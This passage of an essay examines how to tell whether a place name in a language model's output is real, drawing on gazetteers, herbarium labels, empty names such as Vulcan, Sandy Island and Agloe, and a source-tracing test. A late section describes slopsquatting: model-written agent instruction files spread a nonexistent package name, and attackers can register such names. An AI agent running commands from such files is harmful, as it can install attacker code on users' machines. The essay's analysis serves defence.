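Wang and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more about cities with less written about them. The relation scores support this, but the existence scores don't, since the models did better on Kabul and on Sucre, in Bolivia, than on London. This may be because the map data for Kabul and Sucre cover mostly prominent places, which are easier to recognise.

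The labels also depend on a lookup. Wang and colleagues had a language model make up the false names, then removed any that appeared in their data from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, or from the company Foursquare. If Beijing has a real Silver Spoon Cafe that is missing from both, a model that recognised it would have been marked wrong.

A model could instead help match names with entries. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, from November 2026, tests five text encoders. A text encoder is a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that a program can find the gazetteer entry with the most similar list. Encoders used this way make odd mistakes. For a query about Australia, one ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, above every major Australian city.

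*Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* compares this free search with one that follows the gazetteer's hierarchy, choosing likely continents first, then countries within them, then provinces, then cities. On news articles about epidemics, the hierarchy raised the proportion of names that the encoder EmbeddingGemma placed in the right country from 70% to 90%, but the proportion placed within 161 kilometres of the right location rose only from 53% to 56%. On local newspapers, where many places have the same name, the proportion placed within 161 kilometres fell from 47% to 36%. These results are a good reason to keep the gazetteer, though they offer little help with telling one small place from another.

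The experiment included no invented names, and a search for the most similar entry always returns something. When the exact place is missing, the system is supposed to return the region that contains it, so Tasmania would count as a good answer for "Weldborough Hot Springs". This is useful for mapping a news story, but a tester who treated Tasmania as a match would accept an invented spring as real. An encoder can suggest candidates, but the tester still needs a separate rule for accepting them.

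### Real places without entries

Botanists label each plant they collect with where they found it, and the labels often mention farms, huts and road junctions that no map names. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* uses such labels from a New Zealand herbarium to find gaps in gazetteers. The researchers extracted the place names from 13,746 descriptions and looked them up in the official national gazetteer, GeoNames and OpenStreetMap, with a similarity threshold of 80%. They found no match for 520 of the names in any of the three.

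They then checked 50 of the 520 by hand. Thirty were real gaps, including sheep stations, survey marks, a school and a tearoom. The other 20 were extraction or matching errors. Some labels used abbreviations ("Cobb V." for Cobb Valley) or informal variants ("Bowscale Lake" for Bowscale Tarn). In other cases the program had mistaken an ordinary word like "Airport" for a name. One collector had misspelled Mt Rochfort as "Mt Rockfort". By the formula above, the wrong letter alone gives a similarity of 91%, but if the gazetteer spells out "Mount Rochfort", the similarity is exactly 80%.

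A detector that treated every failed lookup as an invention would have been wrong about all these places. The labels themselves attest the names that the gazetteers lack, and they are good evidence because the collectors had usually been close to the places they named. For example, "Cabstand" is in none of the gazetteers, but it appears on four labels from Banks Peninsula, and a government leaflet about local walks gives it as the name of a road junction.

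The labels also show roughly where Cabstand is, because each one gives the coordinates of a plant. A plant at 43.7949° south was "north of Cabstand", so Cabstand is south of that latitude. Another, at 43.8039° south, was "southeast of Cabstand", so Cabstand is north of that one. These two labels alone place it within a strip that measures one kilometre from north to south.

To test this, the researchers hid the coordinates of 365 places that are in the gazetteer and estimated them from labels. A statistical method that combined all the clues for each place had a median error of 1.43 kilometres. GPT-5.1 had a median error of 1.80 kilometres when asked to explain its reasoning. The researchers replaced each place's name with "Kolombo" so that the model had to use the labels rather than what it had learned about the place. Both methods were off by more than 161 kilometres for two places. One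 was Rockdale, where the plants labelled "near Rockdale" came from far away from the Rockdale in the gazetteer. The researchers suspect errors in the data, though the collectors may have meant a different Rockdale.

Historians welcome names that are missing from gazetteers. A 2023 guide to the World Historical Gazetteer describes a contributed place that matches no existing record as "a very welcome new 'seed'". Elliott gives the example of a settlement of people called the Krollenians, which scholars know from a newly published inscription in Turkey. Before the inscription was published, a lookup would not have found the name. The historian is right to treat a missing name as a discovery because it comes from an inscription or document that somebody wrote about the place. A name in a model's output may have no such source, so a tester may be right to treat its absence from a gazetteer as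 a warning.

### Searching the web

Web search can find places that gazetteers haven't added yet or never will. A suburb founded this year may appear in a council's planning notices, and a swimming hole whose name only local people use may appear in a club's newsletter. A tester should search for the whole name in quotation marks, together with the county or river, and read the results. A useful page describes the same kind of place in the same location as the model does. The page is stronger evidence if it is older than the model's output and contains something, such as a photograph or a closure notice, that suggests its author had been there.

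A page can contain the name without being about the supposed place. For example, "Storyhouse", the made-up Hong Kong bookstore in HalluLens, shares its name with a real theatre and library in Chester, England. On the causal-historical theory, the theatre's website is no evidence for the bookstore, because the two uses of the name have no common history. A descriptivist would also reject it, because a theatre in Chester doesn't fit the description of a Hong Kong bookstore. A page may also have been copied from the model's own article or written by another model.

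Failing to find a name is weaker evidence that a model invented it in some languages and regions than in others. The text encoder study describes digital gazetteers as largely administrative, with gaps in historical, colloquial and multilingual names. The researchers who studied herbarium labels from New Zealand, which is well mapped, expect more gaps elsewhere. The web probably has similar gaps, since few pages will mention a village where few people write online.

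A tester can reduce the problem by searching in the local language. Gazetteers that store names in several scripts help with this. According to the World Historical Gazetteer's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a search for "Beijing" also finds the name in Chinese characters. But this works only for places that have an entry, and obscure villages often don't.

### How often a lookup goes wrong

Measuring a lookup's accuracy properly requires running it on a mix of real and invented place names and counting both false alarms and misses. None of these studies did that, but some of their figures give a partial idea of how accurate lookups are.

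The herbarium labels provide the closest thing to a false-alarm rate. The 520 missing names amount to 3.8% of the 13,746 descriptions. The rate for distinct names is probably higher, because the same name can occur in many descriptions. If it were 3.8%, and the other assumptions of the earlier Bayes example held, about three quarters of the names missing from all three gazetteers would be invented, which would be good enough for a warning, at least in New Zealand.

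Tests of travel planning give a model a database of places and check whether its plans stay within it. This can overstate how often the model invents places, because a real restaurant that the database omits also counts against the model. In *TripTailor* (2025), 96.6% of GPT-4o's plans stayed within the database, compared with 78% of o1-mini's, but the other 22% of o1-mini's plans did not necessarily contain invented places. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) also treats places outside its database as hallucinated. *ItinBench* (2026) uses the more careful term "out of pool" and allows that a model may have learned of such places in training.

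The best available figures for web search come from Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure, which missed 19% of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Those items came from Wikipedia, so both the facts and the names were easy to find online. The false alarm rate for hamlets is likely to be higher.

The herbarium labels could supply the real names for a better test. A researcher could take the 30 confirmed gaps and others like them, then invent an equal number of names by recombining parts of the real ones, such as "Driscoll Station" from Driscoll Trig and Beltana Station. Looking up both sets in a gazetteer and on the web would measure how well the lookup works for obscure places, where people need it most.

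## Names with a record of use and no place behind them

A gazetteer entry or an old document shows that somebody used a name, but not that there was anything to name. Sailors have reported islands that nobody could find again, and mapmakers have drawn towns at empty crossroads. Philosophers call a name without a referent an empty name. An empty name that people have used for a century can pass every test described so far: texts describe its supposed bearer consistently, a search of the training text finds it, a model recognises it, and the map shows it.

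### Two planets

In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also disagreed slightly with theory, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter closer to the Sun was the cause. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. (*Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong* credits the hypothesis to Jacques Babinet in 1846.) There is no such planet, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without one.

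Le Verrier seems to have proposed the name "Neptune" only after Galle had found the planet, not before, as in the version philosophers use. But he could have named it a month earlier, as "the planet that causes these irregularities". "Neptune" and "Vulcan" would then have been introduced in the same kind of way, by an expert with a calculation and a description precise enough to guide a search. Nobody could have told from the two introductions which name referred to a real planet.

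Neptune differs from Vulcan in that anyone with a decent telescope could find it again after the first sighting. People reported seeing Vulcan too. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, told Le Verrier that he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun in March 1859, and two American astronomers reported unknown objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878. Others looked for Vulcan, but nobody could find it again.

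### Where the history of a name stops

Empty names look awkward for the causal-historical theory. "Vulcan does not exist" is true, but it isn't obvious what makes it true if the name stands for nothing. Donnellan (1974), in *Speaking of nothing*, replies that the history of an empty name also leads somewhere. Suppose a child believes in Santa Claus because her parents told her about him. If we ask why she uses the name, the explanation goes back to the parents' story and stops there, because the parents were not talking about anybody. Donnellan calls an ending like this a block. His rule is roughly:

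"N does not exist" is true if and only if the history of people's attempts to refer to something with N ends in a block.

This explains when the denial is true but not what it means. For example, a child can learn that there is no Santa Claus without learning anything about the history of the name.

Under this rule, a tester can look for a block in the history of a name's use. A search without results is weak evidence that an obscure place doesn't exist, as the Bayes calculation for hamlets showed. Finding a block is much stronger evidence, because it explains why people use the name even though there is no such place.

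Bianchi and Bonanini (2014), in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory?*, argue that Donnellan and Kripke, whom philosophers often treat as holding the same theory, explain reference by different histories. Kripke traces the name from user to user, while Donnellan traces how the speaker came to have a certain thing in mind. On Donnellan's view, then, speakers never borrow a name's reference, and each use fixes it anew. The two views give different answers in an example of Kripke's, where two people see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking leaves. For Kripke, the name still stands for Jones, but on Bianchi and Bonanini's reading of Donnellan, it stands for Smith, the man the speakers have in mind.

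On that reading, if language models have nothing in mind, no name in their output refers to anything, which is also the conclusion of Ostertag's argument. For most names that people use, though, the two kinds of history lead to the same place. Sandy Island, discussed below, may be an exception.

### Fiction and legend

In lectures from 1973, published as *Reference and Existence*, Kripke (2013) claims that fiction can't help us choose between theories of reference, because any theory of names allows for fictional ones. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, he thinks that part of the pretence in fiction is that the names in the story meet whatever conditions real names must meet. If descriptivism is right, Conan Doyle's readers pretend that one man fits the descriptions of Sherlock Holmes. If the causal-historical theory is right, they pretend that somebody once gave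 a man that name.

Kripke also distinguishes whether a name comes from fiction from whether it is empty. Astronomers who used "Vulcan" believed they were naming a real planet, but the name is empty. "Hamlet" comes from a play, but Kripke thinks it can refer to a fictional character, which exists because Shakespeare wrote the play, much as a nation exists because of what its people do. By the same reasoning, "Bikini Bottom" could refer to a fictional city, though that city has no physical location.

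"Weldborough Hot Springs" is more like "Vulcan" than like "Hamlet", because the travel article presented the springs as real. In *Kripke on empty names*, Schwarz complains that an early paper of Kripke's takes its examples mostly from fiction and considers only simple sentences such as "Sherlock Holmes is a detective". The complaint is fair when it comes to invented places, since pretence can't explain what visitors are doing when they sincerely ask the way to a spring that doesn't exist.

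Legends cause the opposite difficulty, because the chain of use may lead back to something real. "Jonah" may refer to a real prophet even if nearly every story about him is false. Yet Kripke doubts that children who talk about Santa Claus refer to the historical saint, even if a chain of use connects them to him. He gives no rule for telling the two cases apart. Place names raise the same problem. Arcadia is a region of southern Greece, but poets also used its name for an imaginary country of shepherds. A tester who traces the name in a pastoral poem back to Greece will find a real place, but the poem may not be about it.

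### Sandy Island

In October 2012, scientists crossing the Coral Sea on the research ship *Southern Surveyor* noticed that their maps disagreed. Google Earth and several scientific datasets showed an island 25 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide, labelled "Sandy Island". The ship's navigation charts showed open water. The ship passed 5 kilometres south of the supposed island, and the sea there was at least 1,300 metres deep.

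Seton, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Obituary*, trace the island to a sighting reported from the whaling ship *Velocity* in 1876 and to a British Admiralty chart of 1908. Later charts marked it ED, for "existence doubtful", because other crews had failed to find it. Australian surveyors measured depths of 1,488 to 2,353 metres in and around the spot. The French hydrographic service removed the island from its charts in 1974 and the Australian service in 1985.

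The island remained in the World Vector Shoreline, a database that a US mapping agency had made by digitising old charts and that became a standard source of coastlines for scientists. When news broke that the island did not exist, some scientists objected that several datasets showed it. These datasets were not independent evidence, because their compilers had all used the same digitised outline to decide where land was. One map of the ocean floor gave the island a height of one metre and another gave it two. Satellite records of sea temperature had a gap there because the compilers had left out temperatures wherever the database showed land. GEBCO, the body behind one of the maps, reported that the island had entered its data through the shoreline database.

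Suppose a report from someone who claims to have seen an island is 20 times as likely if the island exists as if it doesn't, and a tester starts with even odds. One report raises the probability that the island exists to 95%, and a second, independent report raises it to 99.8%. With a hundred copies of the first report alone, the probability stays at 95%. If a survey is 1,000 times as likely to find deep water when there is no island, one report and one survey that finds deep water bring the probability down to about 2%, however many databases contain the name.

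No one yet knows what the crew of the *Velocity* saw. Seton and colleagues think it unlikely that the sea wore away a real island, because the water is too deep. They suggest the crew saw a raft of pumice, a volcanic rock that floats. Pumice from a 2001 eruption near Tonga drifted within 20 kilometres of the spot about 200 days later, and in 2012 aircraft crews saw a raft much larger than Sandy Island. GIM International's *Sandy Island Mystery Solved 33 Years Ago* gives another possibility, an error in the ship's position.

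On the causal-historical theory, what the name stood for may depend on what the crew saw. If they saw a real island or reef and recorded the wrong position, "Sandy Island" may have referred to that island or reef despite the error. If they saw a raft of pumice, they pointed at something, but it was not an island. Donnellan might allow that they had the raft in mind and referred to it. Devitt and Sterelny require whoever introduces a name to have the right general category in mind, which suggests that the name was empty from the start. For a descriptivist, the name on the charts is empty whatever the sailors saw, because nothing near 19° south and 160° east fits the description of a sandy island, and this is also what a ship's captain needs to know.

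### Agloe

The first people to use the name "Agloe" knew that no such place existed. Otto G. Lindberg, director of the map company General Drafting, and his assistant Ernest Alpers made the name by mixing their initials and printed it beside a dirt road in upstate New York. If it appeared on a competitor's map, they would know that the competitor had copied theirs.

According to WRVO's *An Imaginary Town Becomes Real, Then Not. True Story* (2014), Agloe soon appeared on a Rand McNally map. When Lindberg accused the company of copying, its lawyers replied that a building called the Agloe General Store stood on the spot. The store's owners had found the name on an Esso road map, which Esso had bought from Lindberg's company.

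If this is true, a name that began in a block later acquired a bearer. The mapmakers weren't naming anything, but the shop's owners thought they were using the place's existing name and may have unintentionally given it that name. Michaelson's unintended baptisms allow for this, as do Devitt's repeated groundings. Agloe was still not a town, since a driver could have bought groceries there but would not have found a hotel or a railway station.

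The evidence for the shop is weaker than the story suggests. A cartographer, Frank Brown, told the story to a society of road map collectors in 2002, about seventy years after the event. Longtime residents told the *Times Herald-Record* in 2016 that there had never been a general store there, only a fishing lodge whose new owners renamed it Agloe Lodge. A newspaper reported in May 1930 that a company called Agloe Lodge Farms had been incorporated. This also suggests that the name was on maps before the 1930s, when WRVO says it was invented. The family that sold the land suspected that the company was a front for Rand McNally. The lodge is therefore supported by a dated notice and residents' memories, but the evidence for the shop may be a single man's account that many others have repeated.

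Official lists don't settle whether a named place exists either. In February 2014 the US Geological Survey added "Agloe (Not Official)" to its database of names, and a few weeks later Google removed Agloe from its maps.

### Chains that begin with a model

Programs can add to the record of an empty name even if nobody decides to repeat the name or believes that the place exists. Google Maps once showed a settlement called Argleton among empty fields in Lancashire, and websites that sort information by place then listed local businesses and weather reports for Argleton.

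A model can also be the first to use a name. As far as anyone knows, the Tasmania Tours article was the first text to mention Weldborough Hot Springs. A tester who searched the web a month later would have found the article, and any page that repeated it would have looked like a second attestation. If developers include those pages in a later model's training text, that model may recognise the name and describe the springs consistently. The history of the name still ends in a block, but the earlier tests become less reliable for the invented names that spread furthest.

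#### A package that came after its name

The best-documented chain of this kind involves the software name "react-codeshift". In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes finding it in instruction files that told AI agents to download and run a package of that name. No such package had ever existed. A model had apparently combined the names of two real ones, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

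By January 2026, 237 public code collections contained the name. Eriksen traced all of them to a single change in October 2025, when somebody added 47 model-written instruction files to one collection. About a hundred of the others were direct copies. One user had put the files into more than 30 collections of his own, and somebody had translated them into Japanese. The 237 hits therefore amount to only one independent attestation, which a model produced.

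On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the name himself, with an empty package, so that no attacker could. After the first day, the package was downloaded one to four times a day. He thinks these downloads came from agents following the instructions, because placeholder packages usually get no downloads after the first day.

The name now has a bearer, but the older instructions were not about it. They describe a tool that updates outdated React code, and Eriksen's package contains no such tool, so by the descriptivist rule the name in those files is still empty. On the causal-historical theory, his registration is a new baptism, and the older uses don't trace back to it. A computer that runs the command still fetches whatever is registered under that spelling. This amounts to a very simple description theory, on which "react-codeshift" stands for the package registered as "react-codeshift".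 Kripke's charge of circularity doesn't apply, because the registry determines which package has the name without relying on what users mean by it.

#### How often it happens

Attackers can exploit this rule by registering an invented name and waiting for models to recommend it. This attack is called slopsquatting, and *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) gives a first-hand account of the term's origin. Seth Larson suggested the word in a conversation in April 2025, and the account's author posted it online.

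In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how many names were available to attackers. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 distinct names of packages that did not exist. On average, invented names made up at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models. In a later article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues reported that about 45% of the invented names came back every time they repeated the prompt, so an attacker can predict those names.

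The leading models of 2026 invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. Churilov found that 3.6–5.0% of the package names from the five models he tested were invented. Small models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the names it gave, and all eight models tested invented some.

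Spracklen and colleagues warn that checking a name against the registry fails once an attacker has registered it, and that attackers can also add documentation and a project page to make a package look genuine. Churilov's method avoids part of the problem by comparing dates. He counts a name as real if the package already existed when the model produced the name, and as invented if somebody registered it afterwards.

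Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 had been registered as packages within about six months. At least one of these packages carried malware, one was an empty reservation and another was just empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. He had accidentally published the names that all five models invented, so he could also test whether publication attracts registrations. Publication made no visible difference, as 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones had been registered, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. About 99% of the invented names were still missing from the registries after six months, so a lookup would catch nearly all of them, though not necessarily the ones attackers care about. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware.

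*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) seems to contradict this, mostly because it defines invented names differently. Its detector flagged 179 package names as invented, and half of them were already registered. The detector flags a registered package if features such as its number of maintainers and the lack of a project page make it look suspicious, even if the package was registered before the model gave its answer. One name, "pil", accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on registered packages. Programmers have long written "PIL" in their code to use an image library that they install as "Pillow". By my count of the cases the paper lists, at least 54 of the 90 flags are for short names like this one for well-known projects.

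For the purposes of reference, models did not invent these names. People used "PIL" for the image library long before any model did, so on the causal-historical theory the name refers to that library. The registry's "pil" is a different package, and a program that installs it gets the wrong one. The user needs a correction, as with "Orangeotild". Churilov similarly corrected his own list, removing 26 names because models had used them correctly in code to call real packages.

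### What the earliest sources rest on

Finding the earliest independent attestations and checking how their writers knew about the place is a better test than counting attestations. A survey, a visit, a dated photograph or an official act of naming puts someone in contact with the place, which makes that person one of Evans's producers, unlike someone who copies a list.

1. Trace each independent line of sources back as far as possible.
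2. Find out what the earliest source in each line rests on: contact with the place, an inference, a story, another text or a model's output.
3. Check that the thing its author encountered is the kind of thing the name now supposedly stands for, and that the contact came before the model's output.
4. Look for later visits or surveys that should have found the place and didn't.
5. Accept the name if a line rests on contact and nothing better contradicts it. Reject it if every line ends in a block, or if a good search found nothing there. Otherwise leave the case unresolved.

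Emerald Island shows why the fourth step is necessary, because it was reported twice and does not exist. In December 1821, the crew of the sealing ship *Emerald* reported a mountainous island south of Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica. An American expedition found no trace of it in 1840. Decades later another captain reported seeing it, and in 1909 the *Nimrod* searched for it without success.

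| Name | What the earliest sources rest on | Result of the test | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | A calculation, then sightings that anyone could repeat | Unresolved, then accepted | Yes, once Galle had looked |
| Vulcan | A calculation and sightings that nobody could repeat | Accepted in 1860, rejected after failed searches | Only later |
| Santa Claus | A real saint, and stories about a man who brings presents | Rejected at the third step | Yes |
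| Sandy Island | One ship's report | Accepted until surveyors found deep water | Only later |
| Emerald Island | Two ships' reports | Accepted at first, rejected after the searches | Only later |
| Agloe, the town | Two mapmakers' initials | Rejected | Yes |
| Agloe Lodge | A notice of 1930 and residents' memories | Accepted | Yes |
| Agloe General Store | Perhaps one man's account | Unresolved | Nobody knows |
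| Argleton | A map entry of unknown origin, with fields on the spot | Rejected | Yes |
| Weldborough Hot Springs | A model's output | Rejected | Yes |
| react-codeshift, in the 2025 files | A model's output | Rejected | Yes |
| react-codeshift, in the registry | Eriksen's registration | Accepted | Yes, but it is not the tool in the files |
| pil, for the image library | Long use by programmers | Accepted | Yes, but installing "pil" fetches something else |

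The test works best on names that began in a model or as a trap, because nobody ever encountered a place to report. Its worst errors come from sincere people who were mistaken about what they saw. An early tester would have accepted Sandy Island on the word of the *Velocity*'s crew, and only later visits could have corrected the mistake. Such mistakes should matter less on land, where a visitor can usually return to the same spot, but a remote canyon that one hiker described in 1920 would raise the same doubt.

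Someone can also forge evidence of contact. Anyone can now generate a convincing photograph of a hot spring, so a picture that a newspaper printed in 1985 is much stronger evidence than one that first appeared online last month. Registering a software package really does name it, but an attacker can do this as easily as an honest programmer can. The test can therefore show that a package exists and when it got its name, but not whether it is safe to install.

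Many real places will remain unresolved because nobody recorded how their names got onto the map. The only record of a hamlet may be an entry in a government list that gives no source. In a well-mapped country, it's reasonable to assume that such an entry came from a surveyor or a local official, and to accept it unless there is evidence against it. That assumption is less safe far from land, or where compilers have merged old charts without checking them. For example, a government database kept listing Sandy Island, which doesn't exist.
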